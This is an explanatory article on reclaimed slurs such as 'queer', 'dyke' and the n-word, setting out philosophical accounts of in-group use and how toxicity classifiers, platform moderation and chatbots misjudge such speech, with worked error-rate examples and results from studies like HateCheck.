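# Reclaimed slurs and in-group speech: how AI moderation and refusal systems treat identity terms

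## What reclaimed slurs are and where AI systems meet them

A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to a group, such as a race, caste, gender or sexual orientation. Members of the group sometimes reclaim the word by using it among themselves to express pride, solidarity or affection, or simply to name what they are. Software that moderates online speech or answers people's questions therefore has to deal with two opposite uses of the same word.

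A lesbian who helps run her town's Pride picnic, delighted with the turnout, might post "The queers have taken over the park again." A straight man who lives across the road and wants the picnic gone might post the same sentence an hour later. Anyone who knows them both will read hers as a boast and his as a complaint about the sort of people in his park. A reader who has only the words cannot tell which is which. Many real posts include clues, such as a rainbow emoji or a photograph, but many others don't.

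The woman belongs to the in-group, the people the slur targets, and the man belongs to the out-group, everyone else. Membership depends on the word. For example, a white gay man is in the in-group for "queer" but in the out-group for the n-word.

Researchers who label reclaimed slurs often need to know who is speaking, and sometimes that is still not enough. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing the n-word, the f-slur (for gay men) or the b-word (for women). They count a use as reclaimed when members of the community that took the word back use it with one another to show pride, comradeship or a shared identity, and as derogatory when it demeans or targets that community. At least five community members labelled each post under the instruction "Suppose the author is in-group." Even on that assumption, reclaimed uses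 made up only about 59% of the posts.

### Three words at different stages

"Queer" entered English in the sixteenth century, meaning "strange" or "peculiar". By the late nineteenth century, people were using it against men suspected of having sex with other men. Some masculine gay men in early twentieth-century New York nevertheless used it for themselves, until a younger generation came to prefer "gay" and scolded older men who kept the old word. Deliberate reclamation came later, during the AIDS crisis. Activists founded the group Queer Nation in March 1990, and that June "Queers Read This", an anonymous flier circulated at the New York Pride parade, argued that the word was a weapon worth stealing from homophobes. Universities now teach queer studies, and many people use "queer" as an ordinary umbrella term for sexual and gender minorities. Some LGBTQ people still hear it as an insult,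 and people can still use "the queers" as one.

"Dyke", a word for lesbians, is only partly reclaimed. Its origin is obscure. In the 1950s straight people used it as an insult, and so did lesbians of higher social status when they spoke of the rougher women in the bars, so in-group use need not be friendly. Lesbian writers and activists took the word up in the 1970s, and Alison Bechdel's comic strip *Dykes to Watch Out For* ran from 1983 to 2008. When the motorcycle group Dykes on Bikes applied to register its name, the United States Patent and Trademark Office refused, saying the word disparaged lesbians. The office reversed its decision after the group's lawyers submitted hundreds of pages of evidence about how lesbians now used the word. Hostile use continues, and an outsider who says "dyke" casually takes a bigger risk than one who says "queer".

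The n-word comes from the Latin for "black". The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates its first derogatory use to 1775, and by the middle of the nineteenth century it was an open slur. Many Black Americans also use it among themselves as a neutral or friendly term, mostly in a form that ends in "-a". From outsiders it remains about as taboo as any word in English. But in surveys from 2006, nearly a third of white Americans and two-thirds of Black Americans said they had used the word in the previous five years. Some Black writers want everybody to stop using it, in either spelling. The "-a" ending gives software a clue to how the word is meant, which "queer" and "dyke" lack, but the clue is weak because anybody can type it.

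Philosophers and linguists have several competing explanations of why it matters who uses a slur. For an AI system, the more immediate question is whether it has any information about the speaker.

### What each kind of system sees of the speaker

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or harmful. The long-standing example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's unit Jigsaw. A website sends it a comment, gets back a score (usually a probability between 0 and 1), and decides what to hide, delete or show to a moderator. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect and would probably drive people out of the conversation. This definition is based on a comment's effect, which for the park post depends heavily on who wrote it and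 who is reading.

The classifier receives very little of this. Google's specification for requests has fields for the comment, its language, its context (the article and parent comment, or a list of earlier messages) and an identifier of the community where the comment appeared, but none for the author. The community identifier comes closest, since Google wanted it for exploring models suited to the norms of particular communities, but it identifies only a forum. If the organiser and her neighbour post in the same place, with the same surrounding messages, their requests are the same.

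Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for the research fields that used it as a measurement tool. Not all of its replacements have an input for information about the speaker. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that takes text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race, gender or sexual orientation. Under that definition, the organiser's post is acceptable, but the neighbour's may well not be. A developer could add the author's biography before each post, but the model would then score the biography too.

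OpenAI also concedes in the same document that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes because its training data is. To address this, OpenAI used artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a demographic group or an object like "black blanket". It labelled the sentences about groups as hate and those about objects as safe. These examples may well help a classifier distinguish insults aimed at groups from negative statements about objects, but they contain no information about who is speaking.

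Some newer classifiers are language models that take a written policy along with the post. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the systems in the audit by Chance and Chang, returns a probability that the post violates the policy in its prompt. Whoever writes the prompt can add a sentence about reclaimed language or about the post's author.

On a large platform, the classifier is one part of a longer pipeline. Facebook at first relied on users to report bad posts (King and Gotimer, *How We Review Content*, 2020), and automated detection gradually took over more of the work. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, the reviewers handle what the technology misses or cannot settle alone.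 The technology can also act on a user's report without human review whenever it can analyse the reported post. Users can appeal a removal, and Meta has an outside Oversight Board for a few hard cases.

A platform of this kind has far more information about the speaker than a classifier receives, including the account's name, photograph, biography and often years of earlier posts. But the biography can't inform the decision if a model scores only the text or a reviewer sees only the post. The organiser may not be able to explain herself until she appeals, after the picnic is over. Meta's rules make an exception for self-referential use, which is a speaker's use of a slur for themselves or for a group they count themselves in. If Meta deletes her post anyway, that is overenforcement, the removal or punishment of speech that the platform's own rules allow.

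Chatbots encounter slurs differently, because the user is asking for something. A woman might want help with a birthday toast for a friend who proudly calls herself an old dyke. The chatbot can write the toast, write it without the word, or decline. Declining all or part of a request is a refusal. The chatbot can base its decision only on the conversation, instructions from the company running the product and, in some products, notes from earlier chats. The user can say that she is a lesbian, but the chatbot cannot check, and a hostile user can make the same claim.

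A classifier may also screen what passes between the chatbot and the user. OpenAI offers developers moderation scores for both the user's input and the model's reply, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block text automatically. A developer who ignores that advice could block a toast that the chatbot was willing to write.

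### Counting the mistakes

These systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that a system flags or removes, like the organiser's post, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through, like the neighbour's. Precision and recall describe how often these errors happen. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags. The figures below are invented and describe a system that checks 100 posts.

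| Posts | Flagged | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless, all others | 1 | 69 | 70 |
| All posts | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The system flags 24 posts, of which 16 are harmful, so its precision is 16/24, or 67%. It catches 16 of the 20 harmful posts, so its recall is 80%. Overall, it classifies 88 of the 100 posts correctly. But it flags seven of the ten harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur, compared with one of the 70 other harmless posts. Nearly all of the false positives therefore affect people who use reclaimed slurs, and precision and recall for the whole set don't show this.

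Error rates vary considerably between classifiers. For *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, researchers ran two classifiers on examples they had unanimously judged harmless, so every flag was a false positive. A filter used to prepare Dolma, a large text corpus, marked 7.81% of the examples as toxic, while a version of HateBERT that performs well at detecting implicit hate speech marked 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs were rated the most toxic, although some other slang terms were rated just as toxic.

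A developer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. A higher threshold spares more harmless posts but misses more harmful ones, so precision usually rises while recall falls. To summarize performance across all thresholds, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Its model reached 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment on a test set of public data in September 2024. Those scores are averages over the whole test set, so a result like the one in the middle row of the table could go unnoticed in them too.

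No threshold can sort both posts about the park correctly. A fixed model gives identical requests the same score, so both posts stay up or both come down, and either way one of the two decisions is wrong. More training on text alone does not change this, because a system needs information from outside the post to get both right.

Researchers have started trying to build systems that take account of the speaker. MultiPRIDE, a shared task in which teams build systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English, supplies tweet authors' biographies when available. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to estimate, from a tweet and its author's biography, how likely the author is to belong to the LGBTQ+ community. A second model uses what the first learned when classifying the slur.

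A speaker-sensitive rule may allow or forbid the same words depending on who says them. It would leave the organiser's post up and take down her neighbour's, which many people would want. But it would also give a company a reason to find out, or guess, which of its users are gay.

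## Why the same slur can insult from one speaker and not from another

Explanations of why it matters who uses a slur differ on which fact about the speaker determines whether the word insults. A moderation system that followed one of these explanations would have to establish that fact.

Three test cases all use the n-word in its "-a" form, so the word stays the same while the speaker changes. In the first, a Black woman in a doctoral gown captions her photograph "Not bad for a n-word from Cleveland." In the second, a white drummer writes "my n-word" under a public picture of his band's bassist. His bandmates are all Black, call one another by the word, and are happy for him to do the same. In the third, a white fan uploads a video of herself singing along to a rap song without skipping the word.

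### A ban with exemptions

In *Slurring Words*, Anderson and Lepore (2011) reject the usual explanation of why slurs offend, which is that the word conveys contempt through its meaning or some other convention. They reject it because the insult remains when a statement containing a slur is denied, describes a past opinion, or reports someone else's words. If somebody calls Klaus a kraut, the reply "No, he isn't" denies only that Klaus is German and leaves the insult standing. "I used to think krauts were rude" is offensive even though the speaker no longer thinks so. A woman who reports that "Eric said a b-word ran for president" has used the slur herself, even if Eric said "a woman".

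They argue instead that slurs are simply forbidden words. The offence comes from breaking the ban, so a slur can offend wherever it occurs, even between quotation marks. That would explain why newsreaders say "the N-word" even when quoting somebody else. The targeted group usually imposes the ban, and its reasons may have to do with the word's history or with who introduced it. Declaring a ban is not enough if people ignore it. In 1988 Jesse Jackson told the Democratic National Convention that people should stop saying "black", but many African Americans had good associations with the word and kept using it.

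Anderson and Lepore view reclamation as exempting members of the group from the ban on a slur, much as sanctions generally exempt medical supplies. They prefer this account to the idea that the word has acquired a second, friendly meaning. They argue that any speaker can use an ambiguous word in whichever sense she likes, so outsiders should be able to use the friendly sense too.

The graduate is therefore exempt, although not unconditionally, since a Black speaker can still use the word to insult Black people. The fan breaks the ban by saying the word, no matter who wrote the song. The drummer's case is less clear, because Anderson and Lepore allow that a group may exempt selected outsiders once in-group use is widespread. They mention the white writer Carl Van Vechten, who used the n-word in letters to his friend Langston Hughes. But they decline to say how such exemptions arise or what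 sustains them, and anyone writing a moderation rule would need to know both.

One useful test is to imagine how a member of the targeted group would react to accidentally overhearing the word. Nobody is there to overhear a drummer who says it in a rehearsal room, but thousands of people may see it under a public photograph.

Lepore, in *Inflammatory Language*, has since challenged explanations based on taboo, including, by implication, his own. He now thinks that only certain articulations of a slur (roughly, ways of saying or writing it) set off the bad associations. If he is right, the "-a" spelling might be more useful to a classifier than other theories suggest. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity*, objects that the articulation account cannot explain how people use slurs as tools of derogation. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*,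 argues instead that an articulation offends because listeners recognise a particular word in it. She also thinks that an account based on the word better explains why reclaimed slurs can still give offence.

### Echoing the insult

Suppose a manager promises that new software will save everybody an hour a day. A week later, the whole office is locked out of its files, and someone mutters "What a time-saver." She is repeating the promise to mock it. Relevance theory, a theory of communication introduced by Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber, calls this an echoic use, in which a speaker reproduces someone else's thought and shows her listeners what she thinks of it.

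Claudia Bianchi applied the idea to slurs in 2014, and *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska 2021) sets out her account in detail. In Bianchi's example, two gay friends are talking about a new colleague, Tom, and one says he is sure that Tom is an f-slur. The speaker is asserting that Tom is gay, but he only echoes the contempt in the word, to ridicule the people who mean it. The joke depends on the word keeping its hostile meaning.

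An echo fails if listeners cannot recognise it as one, which is how Bianchi explains the privilege of group members. Membership is strong evidence that the speaker rejects the contempt. An outsider may reject it just as firmly, but he can't make this as obvious, and anyone who overhears him might think he means the insult.

The graduate's caption fits this account well. She echoes the expectation that people like her don't take doctorates, and the photograph refutes it. The drummer's bandmates know what he thinks of racists, so they can recognize the echo, but strangers who see his comment have little to go on except the word and his profile picture. The fan is certainly repeating someone else's words, but the lyric may already be an echo of an insult, and her video doesn't show her attitude to either. Her use probably fails for that reason, and a spoken introduction might be enough to change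 that.

On this view, the speaker's identity is one clue among several, which would suit a system that does not know who wrote the post. A rainbow flag, a reply from a friend or an obviously sarcastic second sentence could provide some of the same evidence. But one reader may recognize an echo that another misses, so the system would also need some idea of who will read the post.

Bianchi's account works less well for words whose reclamation is largely complete, because a university that advertises a job in queer studies is not mocking anybody. Bianchi accepts this and says that words such as "queer" and "gay" have changed their meaning. *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) also separates banter between friends, which has no political purpose, from deliberate reclamation by artists and civil rights groups. Both can be echoic, but only deliberate reclamation aims to change the word's effect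 in public.

### A second meaning

Jeshion treats a change of meaning as central to reclamation. In her 2020 account, which Jusińska also describes, a few speakers begin to use a slur in a new way, others copy them, and the new use eventually becomes a convention. The hostile meaning may die out or survive beside the new one. While both are in use, the word is polysemous: it has two related senses, just as "head" can mean a part of the body or the person in charge of a school.

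She thinks this happens in two main ways. In pride reclamation, members of the group sincerely and publicly call themselves by the word and offer it to everyone else as a suitable name. Her leading example is "queer." In insular reclamation, members use the word mainly to express comradeship in the face of oppression, and they don't offer it to outsiders. The leading example is the n-word. Insular uses often begin as irony, much as Bianchi describes, but pride reclamation doesn't require irony.

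This lets Jeshion answer the objection that anybody could use a second meaning. In its friendly sense, the n-word expresses comradeship between people who face the same discrimination, and the drummer does not face it. So the graduate may use the word in that sense, but the drummer may not, even if his friends are happy with it. The fan may not either, although it is a separate question whether singing a lyric counts as using the word in any sense. A straight drummer could, however, call the bassist the best queer musician in Ohio, because the community has presented "queer" as a word that straight people may use.

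A system built on this account would need the author's identity only for insular words, so a company would not have to ask whether everyone who writes "queer" is gay. The system would still have to distinguish the reclaimed sense of the word from the derogatory one. Outsiders may use "queer" in the reclaimed sense, but a hostile neighbour who complains that "the queers have taken over the park" is using it in the derogatory sense, which is still off limits to them.

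Keeping such a list of words up to date would also be hard. Jeshion classes the b-word as insular. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) use her two categories to label posts in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, but they point out that the word now appears in restaurant names and on lip balm, and that people of all genders use it for both friends and enemies. "Queer" has shifted too. The activists of 1990 meant it to be confrontational, and their flyer told readers that straight people were the enemy. Jusińska, drawing on the linguist Robin Brontsema, recounts that wider society largely missed this and took the word as a synonym for "gay" or "lesbian".

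Jusińska argues that Bianchi and Jeshion describe parts of the same process. A new meaning could plausibly develop through repeated echoes, as people mock the insult, others imitate them, and the friendly use eventually stops depending on the mockery. This seems right for the n-word, but less obviously so for "queer" if Jeshion is correct that pride was sincere from the start.

### "We" and the people one talks with

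Katherine Ritchie compares a reclaimed slur to the pronoun "we". Bianchi lists this as the indexical account, after the linguists' term for words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. Nobody can use "we" literally for a group that leaves the speaker out. A tourist in Japan can say "they drive on the left here", but if she says "we" she is claiming to be a local. A reclaimed slur likewise points to a group that includes the speaker. The comparison is another answer to Anderson and Lepore, since everyone knows what "we" means but not everyone can use it for a given group.

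The graduate belongs to the group that her word picks out. The drummer does not, if that group is Black Americans. But "we" is elastic. Football supporters say "we won" without having kicked a ball, and if the word in the drummer's comment picks out the band and its circle, he is included. The comparison with "we" does not tell us which group he means. Nor does it settle the fan's case, since people who sing "we" in someone else's song are not usually talking about themselves. Her word might keep the reference that the songwriter gave it, which would make the performance something like a quotation. (Whether a chatbot could ever be part of a "we" is a separate puzzle.)

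Luvell Anderson, who co-wrote *Slurring Words*, later developed his own account, which defines the in-group as a community of practice, meaning people who regularly take part in some activity together and develop shared habits of speech. Bands and the regulars at a barber's shop are examples. Ancestry alone does not make someone a member. The graduate very likely qualifies, but a Black speaker who had grown up far from anyone who used the word this way might not. Unlike the earlier accounts, this one gives the drummer a serious claim, although someone could accept it and still hold that a white man never fully joins the relevant community. The fan's claim is weak because knowing the lyrics does not make her part of the community they came from.

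Whether a speaker is an insider can be unclear even to the people involved. Cassie Herbert and Quill Kukla, whom Bianchi quotes, hold that being an insider partly consists in being recognised as one, and that disputes about reclaimed words are often disputes about who belongs to the community. A platform could try to estimate membership from who talks to whom and how they respond, but it would then be analysing people's friendships to judge their choice of words.

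The table compares how the accounts apply to the three posts. The entries for the drummer and the fan are partly inferences, because the theories were mostly built to explain why group members can use a slur.

| Account | Graduate | Drummer | Fan | What a system would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exemptions | Exempt | Breaks the ban unless the group has exempted him | Breaks the ban | The speaker's group, and whom else the group exempts |
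| Echo | Clear | Clear to his bandmates, unclear to strangers | Unclear | The speaker's attitude, and what readers can tell about it |
| Second meaning | Allowed | Not allowed | Friendly sense not open to her | How far the word's reclamation has gone, whether it is insular, and the speaker's group if so |
| "We" | Included | Depends which group he means | May count as quotation | Which group the word picks out, and whether the speaker is in it |
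| Community of practice | Very likely a member | Possibly a member | Not a member | Whom the speaker regularly talks with, and how they receive the word |

The graduate's use of the slur is not an insult on any of the five accounts, and a system given only the fact that she is Black would usually treat her correctly. Knowing only that the drummer is white would settle his case on Jeshion's account but not on the other four. Identity is therefore a much better guide to the easy case than to the contested one, and a company would also need a way to obtain it.

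*The Instability of Slurs* (Davis and McCready, 2020) distinguishes offence from derogation, which helps explain the fan's case. A slur can offend listeners regardless of the speaker's intent, because it calls up a history and a set of attitudes. Derogation depends on the attitude that listeners infer from how the speaker uses the word. The fan may well offend people without derogating anybody.

Some experimental evidence on reported speech fits this. *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs* (Cepollaro and Zeman, 2020) describes studies in which people judged a speaker who said, "Mary said that Lila is a [slur for Italians]." They found this less offensive than calling Lila the slur directly, but still somewhat offensive. The evidence is indirect because singing a slur is different from reporting that someone else said it. If the fan's video is similar, a platform that forbids attacks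 on people has little reason to remove it, but a platform that wants to protect users from the word itself has more reason to do so.

### Whether outsiders can take part

Bianca Cepollaro and Dan López de Sa address the drummer's situation in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*. They argue that outsiders sometimes reclaim slurs successfully, under special circumstances, and that the usual restriction to group members is only an approximation. Their objection is partly methodological, since a definition of reclamation that mentions only members rules out the drummer's attempt before anyone examines what he did.

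Some theorists whose accounts start from group members allow exceptions. Anderson and Lepore exempt some friends. Bianchi thinks outsiders can use a slur in its reclaimed sense when conditions are controlled tightly enough to make their attitude clear. Her example is academics, who were the first outsiders to use "queer" in ways the gay community had approved. Other philosophers think outsiders can at most join a reclaimed use that members have started. According to Cepollaro and Zeman, Leopold Hess holds that hostile use of a slur takes part in a practice of bigotry, while reclaimed use takes part in a different practice, which outsiders cannot join, or at least cannot start. Hess adds that even members can fail if the circumstances are wrong.

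Popa-Wyatt gives a deeper reason for doubt in *Reclamation*. On her account, a hostile slur assigns the speaker a dominant role in the conversation and the target a subordinate one. When the graduate applies the word to herself, the attempt misfires because she does not fit the oppressor's role. If enough members repeat the misfire, a new kind of act develops that gives them the powerful role, and bigots find it harder to use the word in the old way. But the drummer is white, so he can fill the oppressor's role. His good intentions do not make his use misfire, and without a misfire the new kind of act cannot develop from it.

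Herbert and Kukla warn that a word still being reclaimed becomes a slur again when the wrong person uses it in the wrong way, and that no stable rules determine who the wrong person is. Their example is the b-word, which can be funny and empowering from someone in the right position but hurtful when the tone is slightly off.

Another objection is that the bandmates can accept the drummer's use of the slur only for themselves, not for every Black person who comes across his comment. This objection is hard to answer for a public post. It has much less force in a private chat between the band members, where Cepollaro and López de Sa seem to have the stronger argument.

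### The case against reclaiming slurs

Some members of targeted groups think that even insiders shouldn't reclaim these words. They argue that a slur can't be separated from its past, and that hearing it will keep hurting people who remember what it was for. A man who had the f-slur shouted at him throughout school may not care that the person now saying it is gay. Critics also fear that friendly use keeps the stigma going and encourages outsiders to think the word is harmless.

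Cepollaro and Zeman note that not everyone sees in-group uses as expressions of solidarity. They cite Jabari Asim's 2007 book on the n-word and a 2009 article by Sherryl Kleinman and colleagues, who criticise women's use of the b-word for one another. On this view, a woman who calls her friend the b-word may be passing on the sexism she believes she is defying.

Even when reclaiming a word makes it respectable, people's attitudes may not improve. "Black" was meant to be a revolutionary word in the 1960s, but according to Brontsema, white people adopted it merely as a replacement for "Negro", and their racism was "simply given a new mask to wear".

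Anderson and Lepore favour silence as a general policy, although they exempt group members. They agree with the comedian Lenny Bruce that suppressing a word gives it its power, yet they think a slur has to drop out of common use before anybody can reform it. Supporters of reclamation also start from Bruce's point, but they conclude that the way to weaken a forbidden word is to use it.

Supporters reply first that reclaimed slurs help the people who use them. The philosopher Christopher Hom, whom Bianchi quotes, says that reclaiming a slur takes a tool away from racists, toughens members of the group against hearing it and brings them closer together. *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs* presents reclamation as a way for a group to challenge the stereotypes that a slur carries and to define itself. A neutral word is also not always an adequate substitute. In Heather Burnett's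 analysis, which Cepollaro and Zeman summarise, "lesbian" evokes a mainstream social type and "dyke" an anti-mainstream one, so a woman who follows the advice to say "lesbian" may misdescribe herself.

Critics and supporters may also be judging reclamation by different aims. Brontsema distinguishes making a word positive, making it neutral, and deliberately preserving its stigma as a reminder of how society has treated the group. If the aim is to preserve the stigma, reclamation hasn't failed just because the word still hurts. But it can hurt people who never agreed to be reminded, such as the man with the schoolday memories.

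A more abstract objection concerns equality. If it is wrong to think less of people because they are gay, it may seem wrong to think more of them for the same reason, as pride reclamation appears to do. *The Moral Status of the Reclamation of Slurs* (2021) compares reclamation to affirmative action, arguing that a temporary measure that seems to breach equal treatment can be permissible when it counterbalances an existing injustice. On this view, the objection would not show that reclaiming most slurs is wrong, even if it correctly described what reclaimers do. Awkwardly, this reply appears to justify celebratory uses only while the injustice lasts. But the objection does not apply to many reclaimed uses, including the graduate's caption, because they do not praise anyone for belonging to a group.

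Whether reclaiming a slur actually weakens it is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from ten experiments that Adam Galinsky and colleagues published in 2013. In some of them, participants became more willing to use a derogatory label for themselves when given a sense that their group had power, but not when given a sense of personal power. In others, as Bianchi reports, people who applied a slur to themselves felt more powerful, both members and non-members of the group saw them as more powerful, and the word came to seem less negative. Galinsky and colleagues found these effects for derogatory words such as "queer" and the b-word, but not for plain descriptions such as "woman" or for majority labels such as "straight". This suggests that the effects came from defiance and not simply from naming one's group.

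Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis later studied a different word, using the case of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that took its name from a slur. The trademark office had refused to register the name because it considered it disparaging, but the band won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in 2017. The researchers found that reclaiming the word did seem to make it less disparaging and harmful. This supports the general idea that reclamation can defuse an insult, although the study did not repeat the experiments on power.

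The findings count against the claim that in-group use always reinforces stigma, but they don't fully refute the critics. A word can get a lower average rating and still seriously distress the people it has hurt most, and people can feel powerful without having power. Chance and colleagues also found that members of the same group often disagree about particular posts. And the benefits that Galinsky and colleagues measured among observers depended on seeing people apply the label to themselves. Someone who reads the graduate's caption beside her photograph can see that she is describing herself, but someone who reads the same words from an anonymous account can't tell who is speaking and may see only a slur.

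## How toxicity classifiers score reclaimed slurs, and how users respond

A toxicity classifier with no information about the author relies on what it learned from other people's uses of the same words, and for slurs, most of those uses were abusive.

### How a slur gets its weight

Developers train a classifier on thousands of comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. The labellers normally see only the text and nothing about its author. The training procedure raises the weights of words in toxic comments that the model scored too low, and lowers the weights of words in harmless comments that it scored too high. A word like "Tuesday" appears in both kinds of comment and keeps a weight near zero, but a slur appears mostly in abuse, so its weight rises until the average score of comments containing it matches the share of them labelled toxic.

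Some of those labels may be wrong. A labeller who sees "The queers have taken over the park again" without knowing who wrote it may mark the Pride organiser's boast as toxic. More careful labelling would help, but only up to a point. If 88 out of 100 training posts with a slur really are abusive, it is reasonable for the classifier to give the word a large weight, but that weight will also raise the toxicity scores of the other 12 posts.

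The next table uses an invented logistic classifier. It adds up a weight for each word in a post, plus a fixed number called the bias, and converts the total, *t*, into a score between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The bias is −3. The slur, here "dyke" or "dykes", has a weight of +5, "proud" has −0.8, "my" has −0.2, "disgust" has +1.5, and every other word has 0.

| Post | Total | Score |
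|---|---|---|
| So proud of my dyke aunties | −3 + 5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| So proud of my aunties | −3 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −4 | 0.02 |
| Proud that my town has no dykes | −3 + 5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Dykes disgust me | −3 + 5 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Women like that disgust me | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags the three posts that contain the slur and neither of the posts that don't. The niece's affectionate post is a false positive, and the contemptuous last post is a false negative. The slur alone would score 0.88. The friendly words "proud" and "my" lower that to 0.73, but they are far too weak to cancel the slur's weight of 5.

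The niece's post and the one about the town get identical scores because this classifier ignores word order. A better classifier could separate them from their wording alone. The two posts about the park are worded identically, so separating them would require information about their authors. A classifier can therefore misclassify a reclaimed slur because it fails to use information in the text, or because the text doesn't contain enough information.

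Modern classifiers are neural networks, which can respond to combinations of words instead of assigning each word one fixed weight. They can learn that "my" directly before a slur often signals affection, but only if the training data include enough examples. Without those examples, they can behave much like the invented classifier.

### Early tests on identity terms and slurs

A milder version of the problem affects words that aren't slurs. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

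The training data explain why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and "queer" appeared in 0.30% and 0.06%. About 9.6% of the comments in a test set from the same source were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, more than half of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, as were roughly half of those containing "queer". Fewer than a hundred comments contained "queer", which gave the classifier very little data for learning how people use the word.

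Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages that contained the affected terms and were almost certainly harmless. For each term, they added enough to bring its share of toxic comments into line with the rest of the data. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

The researchers measured the effect by adding up the differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by about 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead raised it slightly, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. The classifier's performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

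This remedy suits "gay" better than it suits a slur. "I am a gay man" is harmless whoever writes it, so a developer can reasonably aim to give the word a weight near zero. Hostile uses of a slur are common, and a moderator wants to catch them. Harmless examples are also harder to find, since an encyclopedia has plenty of neutral sentences about gay people but few in which a woman affectionately calls her aunts dykes.

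*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on 3,728 short sentences, 81 of which contain a reclaimed slur. One example is "I'm the freshest n-word in the room", using the form of the slur that ends in "-a". Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended answer. A system can therefore classify these sentences correctly from the words alone.

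They tested four systems. Two were copies of BERT, an openly available language model, which they trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The others were commercial: Perspective API, which they tested in December 2020, and SiftNinja, a filter from the company Two Hat, which they tested a month later. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system classified correctly. (Perspective's figure for "queer" follows from its overall result.)

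| Test sentences | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reclaimed slurs (81) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| N-word, "-a" form (19) | 89.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F-slur, long and short forms (32) | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Queer" (15) | 0 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 0 |
| B-word (15) | 100 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 100 |
| Hateful slurs, for comparison (144) | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |

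All four systems did worse on the reclaimed slurs than a coin toss, which would get about half of them right. SiftNinja missed 91% of all the hateful sentences in the collection, yet it flagged 66 of the 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs. Since it flagged so few hateful sentences, it probably flagged these because of particular words.

The systems could take context into account in some cases. Perspective correctly classified every sentence that used a swear word hatefully and 98% of those that used one harmlessly, such as an expletive followed by "what a day". People swear for many reasons, so training data probably contain plenty of harmless swearing. The two BERT models had the same design but treated the n-word in opposite ways, which suggests that the difference came from the tweets and labels they were trained on.

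Röttger and colleagues warn that passing their test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences are unambiguous by design and average fewer than nine words, so the results don't estimate how often a system makes mistakes on a real platform. But a system that misjudges sentences whose meaning is clear from the text is unlikely to do better when the meaning depends on context. Later researchers reported similar failures on QueerReclaimLex, a dataset of harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs.

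### The drag queens and the white nationalists

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) reports the best-known finding in this area. The researchers ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and compared the results with those for white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity levels than the white nationalists' accounts.

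Dias Oliva and colleagues connect this with mock impoliteness, in which people exchange insults that neither side takes seriously. LGBTQ people can use it to cope with hostility from outsiders. When the researchers read the tweets, they found cases where Perspective had not accounted for a conventionally offensive word's different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

The comparison shows that toxicity and hatred are different. Perspective scores rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue politely for racial separation. The drag queens' higher scores therefore don't mean that they were more hateful, but a platform that used the scores to find hate speech would wrongly prioritize them over the white nationalists.

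An account's average score is also a poor guide to how many of its posts a filter would remove. Suppose a drag queen posts 100 tweets, of which 20 are jokes that score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, for an average of 0.26. A white nationalist posts 100 tweets that all score 0.3, so his average is higher. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would flag 20 of her tweets and none of his. With different scores, the account with the higher average could lose more posts. Finding out which happens in practice requires the distribution of scores and the platform's threshold.

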